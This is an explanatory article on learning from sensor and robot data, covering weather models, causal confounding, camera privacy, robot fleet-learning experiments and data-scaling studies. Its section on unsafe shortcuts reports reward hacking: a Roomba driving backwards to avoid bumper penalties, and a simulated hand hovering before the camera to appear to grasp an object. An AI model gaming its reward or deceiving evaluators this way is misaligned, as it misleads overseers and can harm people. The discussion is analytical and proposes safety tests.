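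Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested the model on them. At short range, it scored up to 40% better on temperature than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This is strong evidence that the model can forecast for places without a station, at least in regions that have stations nearby. An earlier version had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and parts of the polar oceans, where stations are rare. The researchers corrected these by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with values from the conventional physics-based analysis.

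| System | Input when forecasting | Grid spacing | Analysis used in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aardvark | Instrument readings | 1.41° | Yes | Vaughan and colleagues |
| GraphDOP | Instrument readings | About 1° internally | No | Boucher and colleagues |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analyses and satellite images | 0.1° for surface weather | Yes | Rasp and colleagues |

A tenth of a degree is about 11 kilometres at the equator. The mixed approach is ahead for now. Microsoft's *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (May 2026) judged that models working from observations alone still trailed operational systems by a significant margin.

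### What a record without actions leaves out

Weather models can do without a record of actions because a forecast doesn't change the weather. A robot has to predict the result of something it might do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, it needs

p(next | now, do(a)),

the probability of what follows if something sets the action to a, whatever would normally have prompted that action. A passive record gives only what followed on the occasions when a happened.

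Suppose a network measures soil moisture and whether a sprinkler is on. Over 200 days, half of them dry and half rainy, it records the following averages.

| Weather | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90 days, 20% moisture | 10 days, 10% moisture |
| Rainy | 10 days, 40% moisture | 90 days, 30% moisture |

Watering adds ten points in either kind of weather. But a naive model that compares all the watered days with all the others finds

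on: (90 × 20 + 10 × 40) / 100 = 22%
off: (10 × 10 + 90 × 30) / 100 = 28%.

The model estimates that sprinklers make the soil six points drier. This is sound as a forecast, since someone who sees a sprinkler running should expect drier soil than usual. But anyone who used the estimate to decide whether to water would leave the sprinklers off, and the lawn would die.

If the network also recorded the weather, the model could compare watered and unwatered days with the same weather and get the right answer. This works only when the data include whatever prompted the watering. If a gardener turned on the sprinkler because the leaves looked limp, and no sensor recorded the leaves, more data would make the model's estimate more precise without correcting the error.

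A small experiment in which a coin toss decides whether to water on each of 40 days is far more useful. The toss doesn't depend on the weather, so dry and rainy days are split roughly equally between the watered and unwatered groups. With about 20 days in each group, the estimated effect would be ten points, give or take about six, which is rough but has the right sign.

One reply to this argument is that software can work out actions from video. In 2022, OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft and recorded about 2,000 hours of play, along with their key presses and mouse movements. It used the recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action a player probably took at a given moment from the frames before and after it. OpenAI then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and trained a policy on the labelled video. Researchers now try similar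 methods to train robots with video of human hands.

This solves the problem of missing actions well with only a modest amount of labelled experience, but it doesn't supply missing reasons. A camera could establish that the sprinkler was on, but the table above already records that, and the naive model still gets the answer wrong. Video may also fail to show how hard a hand is gripping.

Robot logs can mislead in the same way. If a policy slows down for fragile boxes, slow movements will be correlated with more breakages. Unlike the operator of a weather station, a fleet operator can run an experiment by making some robots, chosen at random, move quickly and comparing the results.

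### When a reading moves equipment

A sensor network can affect its surroundings when its readings control a machine. Surtrac, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, controls traffic signals in Pittsburgh this way. Detectors such as cameras register the vehicles approaching a junction. The program decides the order in which to let them through and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading towards them. In the first trial, at nine junctions in 2012, its developers measured travel times about 25% shorter than under the previous signal plans.

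If the camera registers a shadow as a car, the signal may give a green light to an empty road, and if it misses a cyclist, the cyclist waits. Both errors are annoying, but neither should produce green lights in conflicting directions, because American signal cabinets contain a separate monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if that happens.

Soil-moisture controllers are simpler. A timer schedules the watering, and a buried probe cancels it if the soil is wet enough. In a University of Florida trial run during a wet period and published in 2008, these controllers used about 72% less water on average than a timer alone. A probe that wrongly reads dry allows the scheduled watering, so it wastes no more water than an ordinary timer would. A probe stuck on wet cancels every watering, which can leave the plants without water until somebody notices.

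Both systems limit the damage from at least one kind of false reading by restricting what that reading can trigger. That is harder when the machine is sent to look at people. In 2024, New York's police announced that they would send drones to gunshot alerts, among other calls. To produce these alerts, software classifies sounds picked up by microphones, and people then review the results. Chicago used the same kind of alerts, and its inspector general found in 2021 that about 9% led to documented evidence of a gun crime. Some of the others may have been real, since a shooter may leave nothing behind, but a drone sent to every alert would often film a street where police found no evidence of a gun crime.

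### The people in the recordings

In July 2026, Waymo told police in San Mateo, California, that passengers in one of its cars were firing a gun from the window. The passengers were two 15-year-olds with a toy that fires gel beads. According to Stumpf's *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids*, staff disabled the car and told the riders it was having trouble, which kept them inside while officers took up position. Nobody was hurt, and police said Waymo had been right to call. People made the important decisions, but the events that led to this high-risk police stop began with a camera image.

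It isn't clear why staff were watching. Waymo says it looks at live video only in urgent circumstances, while police told NPR that the company's systems had detected behaviour that triggered a safety response.

Police have also asked for recordings after the event, with mixed results. Video from a Waymo car helped investigators with a hit-and-run in Los Angeles in 2025. Jacobs reports in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* that police obtained a warrant after a burglar used a Waymo car to leave a San Francisco yoga studio in January 2026. By the time they filed it in April, Waymo no longer had the interior video and had blurred the faces of people outside. The company hasn't disclosed how long it keeps recordings.

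Police officers in the Phoenix area repeatedly asked for video of hit-and-runs involving Waymo cars and never received it, according to *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) in The Phoenix Focal, a small local outlet. Waymo said it generally requires a warrant or court order. This policy protects passers-by from casual surveillance, but it can also leave crash victims without evidence.

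There is no public count of requests for Waymo's video. Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases, but NPR notes that these figures cover all its platforms. In 2022, Amazon's camera company, Ring, told a US senator that it had given video to police without the owner's consent 11 times that year, in what it considered emergencies.

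Intruders can steal recordings from connected cameras, but recordings can also leak during training, because labelling them often requires people to look at them. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* obtained images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet. Contract workers in Venezuela who labelled objects in the images had posted them in private social media groups. iRobot said that the machines were development models and that the people in the homes had agreed to the recording. Several testers later told the magazine that they hadn't expected strangers to see the images.

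In the European Union, video of an identifiable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. Whoever controls the recording needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires. The regulation exempts purely household activity, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014, under the preceding law, that a home camera covering a public street falls outside that exemption. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for certain serious crimes and threats.

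The United States has no equivalent general privacy law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location history. The ruling does not stop a company from voluntarily giving police video that its cars recorded on a public street. A company that requires a warrant for such video is largely following its own policy, which it could change.

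The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023, it accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the videos it had reviewed unlawfully, along with the models and algorithms it had derived from them. A similar order against the operator of a robot fleet could require it to replace the policy on every machine.

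## Controlled experiments on robots that learn from one another

For about ten years, laboratories have run comparisons that fleet operators seldom publish. In 2016, Google researchers described up to 14 robot arms that practised picking objects out of bins and pooled their attempts. The best-known successor to that work, QT-Opt, learned grasping from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Later projects extended the method to several tasks at once and used mobile robots to sort waste in office buildings. Wang and colleagues point out that QT-Opt and its multi-task successor mostly handled short tasks and learned largely from scratch. Recent experiments start from a vision-language-action model that can already do the job some of the time, and test whether training on its own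 attempts can make it reliable.

### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, published a method called RECAP in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how a VLA learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections together. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the reward at step t is

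rₜ = 0 at the last step of a success,
rₜ = −C at the last step of a failure,
rₜ = −1 at every other step.

C is a large constant. A critic trained on these rewards predicts a value V(o) for each observation o. In attempts that succeed, this is minus the number of steps left, so V = −400 means that the critic expects success in 400 steps. The training program then calculates the advantage of a movement lasting N steps:

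A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ).

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has 400 steps to go by the critic's estimate. After it moves for 50 steps (one second on these robots), the estimate falls to 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, so the movement saved 50 steps. If the robot had crumpled the sleeve and the estimate had risen to 500, the advantage would have been −150.

Movements whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the person made a good move. The policy trains on both kinds of movement, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is operating, the software always supplies the positive label. This keeps bad attempts in the training data without making them examples to copy.

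Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. On varied laundry and espresso, it more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot setup made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. These long runs were demonstrations without a comparison. The stronger evidence is that RECAP did better than a more conventional reinforcement-learning method trained on the same robot data. These comparisons vary how the policy is trained rather than the size of the fleet, so they don't show what a larger fleet would add.

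### Learning While Deploying: sixteen robots, one policy

In a study published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a single policy to handle eight tasks, using a fleet of sixteen two-armed AGIBOT robots. Four tasks were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer or returning a misplaced item to its shelf. The other four were brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes, each of which took three to five minutes.

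Training began with 652.5 hours of stored records. About half were successful demonstrations, and most of the rest came from earlier policies or from sessions in which people deliberately explored mistakes. Roughly a third of the hours showed failures. The robots then worked for four hours, adding about 60 robot-hours of new experience, while the training servers kept sending them updated policies. In a longer run on the same system, a finished episode typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

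The method has two learned judges. The critic, Q(s, a), scores how likely the robot is to succeed if it makes movement a in situation s, with a small deduction for delay. The value model, V(s), predicts the spread of scores that the critic gives to the movements recorded in that situation. It divides the possible scores into 201 levels and assigns a probability to each. The critic learns to match the target

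y = r + γᴴ · quantile_τ[V(s′)].

Here r is the reward earned during the movement, and s′ is the situation it leads to. Each movement lasts H = 30 steps, or about one second. The discount γ is 0.9999 per step, so later success counts slightly less. The τ-quantile is the score that a fraction τ of the recorded movements do not exceed.

The spread matters because some methods can be much better than the average. Suppose the records contain ten ways of tilting a teapot from the same position, of which seven score 0.2 and three score 0.9. Their average is only 0.41. With τ at 0.8, the quantile is 0.9, which is a fair estimate for a robot that can choose a good method, but with τ at 0.6 it is only 0.2.

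A high τ is risky when the good scores are flukes, so the program adjusts it:

τ = τ₀ − 0.3h, within set limits.

h is 0 when the scores are concentrated at one level and 1 when they are spread evenly over all levels. The starting level τ₀ was 0.6 for the stored records and 0.9 once the fleet was running. When Wang and colleagues replaced the whole arrangement with a more conventional value model that predicts a single number, the average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

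The predicted spread covers different movements, not the different outcomes one movement could have. The critic gives a single score even to a movement that nearly always works but very occasionally breaks the teapot. The value model therefore provides no separate warning of rare but serious accidents.

The second part of the method turns these scores into behaviour. Its target is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

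π_new(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses movement a in situation s, and π_old(a | s) is the probability under the old one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, the program scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential gives movements with higher scores more weight. The temperature λ, which was 2, sets how much more. "Old" means a fixed policy trained by imitation, rather than the version the robots ran a few minutes earlier, so repeated updates cannot carry the target ever further from human demonstrations.

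Suppose the old policy is equally likely to choose either of two grips, which the critic scores at 0.9 and 0.4. With λ = 2, the better grip's probability rises from 50% to 56%. With λ = 0.1, it would rise to more than 99%. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, as the reward implies, a λ of 2 can change the relative odds of two movements by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. These small changes can add up, because a four-minute task contains about 240 such choices. The formula can't give any probability to a movement the old policy would never make.

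Wang and colleagues use a policy that builds each movement by refining random noise, which makes the formula hard to apply directly. They work out from the critic how a finished movement should change, then convert this into a small correction for each refinement step.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Imitation with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
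| RECAP, as rebuilt for this study | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, stored records only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, with live fleet experience | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The average of 95% combines two kinds of score. Grocery tasks are scored by the share of attempts that succeeded, and long tasks by an average over steps, with half marks for a step that needed a retry or had a minor flaw. A robot that completes seven of eight steps but never serves the tea could still score 88%. Wang and colleagues don't state how many trials each score is based on, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

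The last two rows of the table, which are the most relevant to fleets, compare the same method before and after live experience. Most of the improvement came on the long tasks, where there was more room to improve. This is good evidence that training on a fleet's own attempts helped, but weaker evidence about the effect of fleet size, because the study used sixteen robots throughout.

### Collective Experience Learning: failures select the examples

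*Learning from Fleet Experience* varied the number of robots. Researchers at Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and the Chinese computing company Infinigence AI published it in October 2026. Their method, Collective Experience Learning, uses failures to select which successful movements to imitate.

The program gives each short run of successful movements a weight w. Whenever a failure retrieves matching stretches, the weight becomes

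w_new = 0.88 · w_old + m,

where m is the fraction of that run that falls inside a matched stretch. The chance of training on a run is its weight divided by the total. New runs start at 0.5. After one failure, a fully matched run has a weight of 1.44 and an unmatched one 0.44. If the next failure is of the same kind, the weights become 2.27 and 0.39, so the program picks the matched run almost six times as often. If the failure doesn't recur, the extra weight fades.

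The paper gives a simplified mathematical argument for this. Suppose a task has K independent stages, and stage k fails with probability φₖ. The chance of completing the task is

J = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φ_K).

In this model, the benefit of training on one successful example of a stage is proportional to the square of the stage's failure rate, φₖ². An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time gives 16 times the benefit of one from a stage that fails 5% of the time. The argument assumes that learning one stage does not disturb another and that the search favours the stages that fail most, so it needs experimental support.

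The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tasks, in three stages. In the first, the policy imitated human demonstrations. In the second, people watched the robots and took over when necessary, and the policy imitated their corrections. In the third, the policy learned only from the robots' own successful movements. After each stage, the researchers ran 120 trials per task, 60 on each of the two robots kept out of training.

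| Task | Demonstrations | Human corrections | Fleet experience | Robots in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 |
| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | |

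The final policies also beat six people who averaged an 80.7% success rate when performing the same tasks by teleoperation. This comparison is limited because people are much clumsier when operating robots than when using their hands. The operators' skill also varied widely: on phone packing, the best two each succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the worst in five.

An experiment with 16 robots packing phones tested the retrieval step. The policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials at the start, 86.7% after training with retrieval, and 64.2% after training that drew evenly on all the stored successes. Pooling experience was therefore not enough to improve the policy, and training on it indiscriminately seems to have made the policy worse.

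Other settings mattered nearly as much. Leaving out the extra second of movement before and after each matched stretch reduced success to 57.5%. Sending the robots a new policy every 100 training steps gave 75.0% success, compared with 86.7% for every 500. The researchers ran these comparisons on the same two test robots as the main trials. If they used the results to choose their settings, the main results are probably slightly too high.

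The method also outperformed RECAP on all five tasks, but the comparison was uneven. For phone packing, the researchers' version of RECAP had 458 new episodes and 978 from the correction stage, and went through one round of improvement. The 96-robot run collected 9,834 episodes, so some of the difference in performance may come from the amount of data.

### Where human corrections stop helping

The same study tested learning from corrections with different numbers of robots. Success on flower arranging and clothes folding was still rising at eight robots, the largest number tested, but the other three tasks followed a different pattern.

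| Robots learning from corrections | Charging a phone | Assembling a stool | Packing a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 59.2% | 80.0% | 32.5% |
| 8 | 59.2% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 16 | Not reported | 63.3% | 67.5% |

The phone-charging and stool-assembly policies performed far worse after training with corrections from one robot than after training on demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that these policies had adapted too closely to one machine, its surroundings and one operator's habits. Collecting corrections on four robots largely solved that problem. With more than four, phone charging stopped improving and stool assembly got worse. Phone packing improved very little between eight and 16 robots.

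*Learning from Fleet Experience* gives limited human attention as a possible explanation, since somebody has to watch each robot and take over at the right moment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the corrections are inconsistent, because different people correct the same mistake in different ways. In their study, corrections lowered the tea-making score from 0.64 to 0.60. Amin and colleagues add that taking over disrupts the task, and that corrections fix large mistakes well but are poor at improving finer qualities such as speed. None of these experiments isolates a cause.

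The levelling off was also less complete than the table suggests. When the researchers pooled the corrections from all phone-packing runs, success rose to 79.2%, so more corrections were still useful for that task. On phone charging and stool assembly, pooling added less than two percentage points to the best earlier result. Corrections seem to help most at the start. The third stage began with policies that had already learned from corrections, so it does not show that a fleet could do without them.

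### Fleet size and data volume

With the robots' own experience, phone packing improved at every increase in fleet size.

| Training robots | Successes in 120 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 95 | 79.2% |
| 4 | 61 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 85 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 104 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 111 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 114 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 118 | 98.3% |

The improvement from 16 robots to 96 is too large to be luck in the test trials, but the difference between 64 and 96 is only four trials and could be luck. The paper reports only one trained policy for each fleet size, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

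Fleet learning made policies worse when the fleet was small. With eight robots, the policies for stool assembly and phone packing performed worse than the ones they started from. The smallest fleet tested did worse than the starting policy on all five tasks, although by only two or three trials on flowers and clothes. The researchers think a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. A company that begins fleet learning with a few robots could therefore make its product worse.

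Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so a fleet six times as large produced roughly six times as much data. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more data. The researchers could test this by running 16 robots for six times as long and comparing the resulting policy with the 96-robot policy. If the two performed equally well, an operator with more time could use a smaller fleet, or perhaps data from another source. If the 96-robot policy still performed better, the likely reason would be differences between machines and workstations.

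Such differences appeared in the 96-robot run, where individual robots completed between 45 and 222 episodes, and some succeeded in most attempts while others failed in most. The two test robots are a small sample of such a varied group.

Large fleets have the clear practical advantage of collecting data quickly even when robots break. Thirty faults affected 22 of the 96 robots during the run but took up only 1.3% of working time, because the software restarted each robot separately. It also discarded commands calculated for a robot before its fault, which could have made the restarted arm carry out a movement meant for a position it was no longer in.

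### What a 98.3% success rate leaves

Outside the lunch break, the 96 robots completed 24 episodes a minute, or 1,440 an hour. The final phone-packing policy failed in two of 120 trials, or 1.67%. At the same pace, that would mean

1,440 × 0.0167 ≈ 24 failures an hour,

or one every two and a half minutes.

The true failure rate could be quite different, because the estimate is based on only two failures. With 118 successes in 120 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 94.1% to 99.5%, or about 7 to 85 failures an hour. The uncertainty may be greater still, because the interval assumes that the trials were independent, and all of them came from two robots.

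A set of 120 trials is too small to show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. That takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At four minutes an attempt, one robot would need more than a week of continuous work, but the fleet could test its own reliability this way in just over two hours.

Most of these failures would be harmless. A phone-packing trial counts as a failure if the lid isn't fully closed or if the robot makes no progress for more than eight seconds. Rules for some other tasks also cover unwanted contact, such as poking the table or knocking over a vase. But the study does not measure force, damage or injury, so its success rate can't be converted into an accident rate.

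The conditions were also easier than those of a working shop or home. Operators labelled outcomes, reset scenes and watched the robots for safety. Each task was fixed in advance and had its own policy, and the test robots were the same model as the training robots. The experiment supports the claim that fleet experience can make a known task much more reliable, but it does not test whether that experience helps with a task the fleet has never attempted.

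### When an unsafe shortcut earns the reward

A robot can learn to take risks if its reward ignores injuries. Suppose it can pack a phone with a careful movement that succeeds 96% of the time and never hurts anyone, or with a quicker shove that keeps the box from slipping and succeeds 98% of the time, but injures a person's hand once in 1,000 attempts. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the shove earns an average of 0.98 and the careful movement 0.96, so training favours the shove.

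An engineer can subtract a penalty c for each injury, which makes the shove's score

0.98 − 0.001c.

The careful movement scores higher only if c is more than 20, that is, if an injury counts for more than 20 packed phones. The engineer can easily set c that high, but it is harder to record the injuries, and the near misses that come before them, so that the penalty can be applied.

Rewards often favour speed as well. RECAP's reward subtracts a point for every step. Learning While Deploying has no such penalty, but its discount has a similar effect. At 30 steps a second, a success that comes one minute later is worth about 84% as much (0.9999^1800). Wang and colleagues' robots finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average than the policy trained by imitation, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer hesitations and retries. Some hesitations waste time, but a robot may also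 pause because a person has reached across the table, and completion times don't show which kind of pause occurred.

The eight-second rule in *Learning from Fleet Experience* has a similar problem. If operators applied it when labelling training episodes, they would have recorded a failure for a robot that stopped for ten seconds to let someone remove a hand, but a success for one that kept moving, missed the hand by a centimetre and closed the box. They would also have added its movements to the examples for the whole fleet to imitate.

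These methods limit dangerous movements somewhat. Learning While Deploying keeps its target close to a policy that imitates people, who presumably avoided dangerous movements in their demonstrations. Collective Experience Learning copies only movements that a robot has already made, usually under supervision. But a risky movement that the old policy makes occasionally can still become more common if it helps the robot complete the task.

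Two robots, one physical and one simulated, learned behaviour that scored well without doing what their designers wanted. In an informal report from 2018, a hobbyist said he had connected a Roomba vacuum cleaner to a learning program that rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper on the back. In a better-documented case from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to have grasped the object.

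Amin and colleagues warn of a related problem with the training method. A common way to strengthen the effect of a "positive" label can push movements to the extremes of their range and cause what they call "aggressive behavior". They found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold for a positive label instead.

The two AGIBOT fleet studies can't show whether their policies learned unsafe shortcuts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety, and neither study reports contact forces or near misses. A direct test would measure the greatest contact force and the closest approach to a dummy hand before and after fleet learning, and compare the results at similar success rates.

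A fleet suits this test because it makes many attempts. A dangerous contact that happens once in 1,000 episodes would have occurred about ten times in the 9,834 episodes of the 96-robot run. A single robot running the average 102 episodes would have had about a 10% chance of experiencing it.

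## Scaling studies: does progress need robot fleets or other data?

The policies in the fleet experiments could handle objects before they began to practise. Scaling studies examine where that general skill can come from and how much data it takes.

A scaling study trains copies of the same model on increasing amounts of data and measures each copy's error on examples kept out of training. Researchers then run the copies on robots to check whether those with lower error also complete more tasks, because a model can match recorded movements more closely on average and still fail at the moment of grasping.

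The results often follow a power law,

F = kN^(−α),

where F is the failure rate, N is the amount of data, and k and α are constants fitted to the results. Suppose a robot trained on 1,000 demonstrations fails 20% of the time, and α is 0.5. With 4,000 demonstrations it would fail 10% of the time, and with 100,000 it would fail 2% of the time. Halving the failures always takes four times as much data. If α were 0.2, it would take 32 times as much.

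### Three studies of up to 20,000 hours

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, tested how much robot data alone can improve a model. They trained LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings made by people teleoperating nine kinds of two-armed robot. Success on 25 test tasks rose across the whole range, with no sign of levelling off.

The finished model still succeeded in only about 17% of attempts on the full set of 100 tasks, compared with 13% for its closest competitor. It had trained on 130 demonstrations of each task for each type of robot, and the researchers tested it on the same machines that had recorded them. People were also controlling the robots during these 20,000 hours, so the data include none of the policy's own decisions, which a working fleet's logs would contain.

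Xiaomi collected its data without robots. Its workers picked things up with Universal Manipulation Interfaces (UMIs), hand-held, camera-equipped grippers that work much like tongs and record the movement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of these recordings, but the scaling tests used only about 20,000 hours because computing power was limited, so they don't show what the rest added.

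The researchers then trained each version of the model on a further set of mostly robot data. They tested each one on four chores, including storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in places and with objects absent from its training data.

| Hand-held data | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

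Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, these failure rates imply an α of about 0.3, so halving the failures takes roughly ten times as much data. On the same curve, a 5% failure rate would take about 4 million hours and a 1% failure rate about 800 million. These estimates extrapolate a long way from very few points. Other changes also help, since a model twice the size succeeded 79% of the time with the same 20,000 hours of data. Still, collecting more hand-held data looks like a slow way to make a fairly capable robot dependable.

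People can record video of their work without using a gripper. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from head-mounted cameras. Software tracked each person's wrists and fingers and converted their movements into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independent movements. The researchers trained models on five amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and then trained each model further on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task.

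The tasks were difficult, such as separating a single card from a deck or transferring liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71. This score gives partial credit (picking up the syringe earns 0.1), so 0.71 does not mean the robots succeeded 71% of the time.

The models' error in predicting human movements followed a slightly different curve,

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D.

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squares. The formula works if D is in thousands of hours, giving an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the hours lowers the error by about 0.002. At that rate the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the curve must flatten before then.

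### Human video compared with robot data

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of pooled robot recordings. It then trained both copies on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks and measured how accurately each copy predicted robot movements on those tasks and on 25 others.

Human video produced lower error than robot data, especially on the 25 unfamiliar tasks, where adding robot data soon stopped helping. The size of the advantage is less clear, because the abstract gives 24% as the reduction in error compared with the same amount of robot data, while the results section gives it as the reduction compared with a model that had neither kind of early training. Increasing the video from 100 to 5,000 hours reduced the error on unfamiliar tasks only modestly, from 0.0234 to 0.0204.

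*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) repeated the comparison in simulation and counted completed tasks. Human video did better than robot data at every amount from 500 to 5,000 hours. At 5,000 hours, the success rate in unfamiliar scenes was 52.3% with human video and 45.6% with robot data. *HumanEgo* (2026) found a larger difference with only half an hour of data. The success rate was 95% with human video alone and 65% with teleoperation alone.

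Variety is the likely reason. Ma and colleagues sampled about two hours from each of their collections and found that the human video covered more objects, places and kinds of movement, and had fewer pauses. The robots in the other collection mostly repeated scripted tasks at a fixed workstation.

These results are therefore stronger evidence against laboratory teleoperation than against working fleets. Robots in 500 different shops would record much more variety than robots at a few workstations. None of these comparisons included data from such a fleet.

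Comparing equal hours of data also ignores a difference in cost. Even the low-cost ALOHA teleoperation station costs about $20,000, according to Ma and colleagues, and it needs a trained operator for every hour of recording. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that collecting a usable example takes several times as long by teleoperation as with a hand-held gripper, partly because someone has to reset the scene and deal with robot faults. Human video would probably have done even better if the comparison had matched spending instead of hours.

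Researchers disagree about whether robot data is still needed. The best policy in *HumanEgo* used none, and the paper advises against spending anything on teleoperation. *HiFi-UMI* also describes policies trained on hand-held recordings alone. Other teams still used some robot data. Xiaomi's had more than 7,200 hours of its own robot recordings available for the later stage of training. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human video makes robot data more effective but does not replace it. The same seems to hold for world models. *Ropedia W0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding human video improved a model's predictions for robots as well as for people.

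Researchers can also improve robot models without collecting more robot data, by making the models larger or changing how they are trained. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of different sizes on about 6,700 hours of robot activity. The larger ones predicted better and planned more successfully. Only those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident. *ScaleVLA* (2026) found that a very large vision-language model helped most where robot data was scarce, and *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) improved results by changing how a model trained on a fixed amount of robot data.

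### The cost of precision

A robot tidying a sofa can be off by several centimetres, but one assembling parts in a factory often can't be off by even one millimetre. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of data needed depends on the precision required. They trained a simulated arm to put a square peg into a square hole, and varied the clearance around the peg and the number of demonstrations. The first two columns below give their results, and the others are calculated from the power law.

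| Clearance | α | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as much | 24 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times | 53 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times | 110 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times | 180,000 times |

The lower figures in the last column are far outside the range the researchers tested, and each data point comes from a single training run. But the trend is steep, and 4 millimetres is still a loose fit by industrial standards.

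For a fixed success rate, Xu and colleagues fitted a second formula,

log N = m / (P − c) + n,

where P is the clearance, m and n are fitted constants, and c is the tightest clearance the system can ever manage. As P approaches c, the number of demonstrations needed grows without limit. In the main experiment, c was 2.35 millimetres.

Changing the equipment or the demonstrations moved that limit. It rose to 3.85 millimetres without the camera on the arm's wrist, and fell to 1.27 millimetres when the researchers replaced cautious demonstrations, in which the arm paused to realign the peg, with direct insertions. The program that produced the direct insertions succeeded only about half the time at 5 millimetres, compared with 98% for the cautious one. But the researchers kept only its successes, which were easier for the policy to learn from. If real robots behave the same way, a company making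 precise parts could gain more from a better camera or better demonstrations than from a larger fleet.

The study covers only imitation, so it doesn't show whether a robot that practises and learns from its own failures would face the same limit. Xu and colleagues suggest testing this next.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of recordings. He wrote that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

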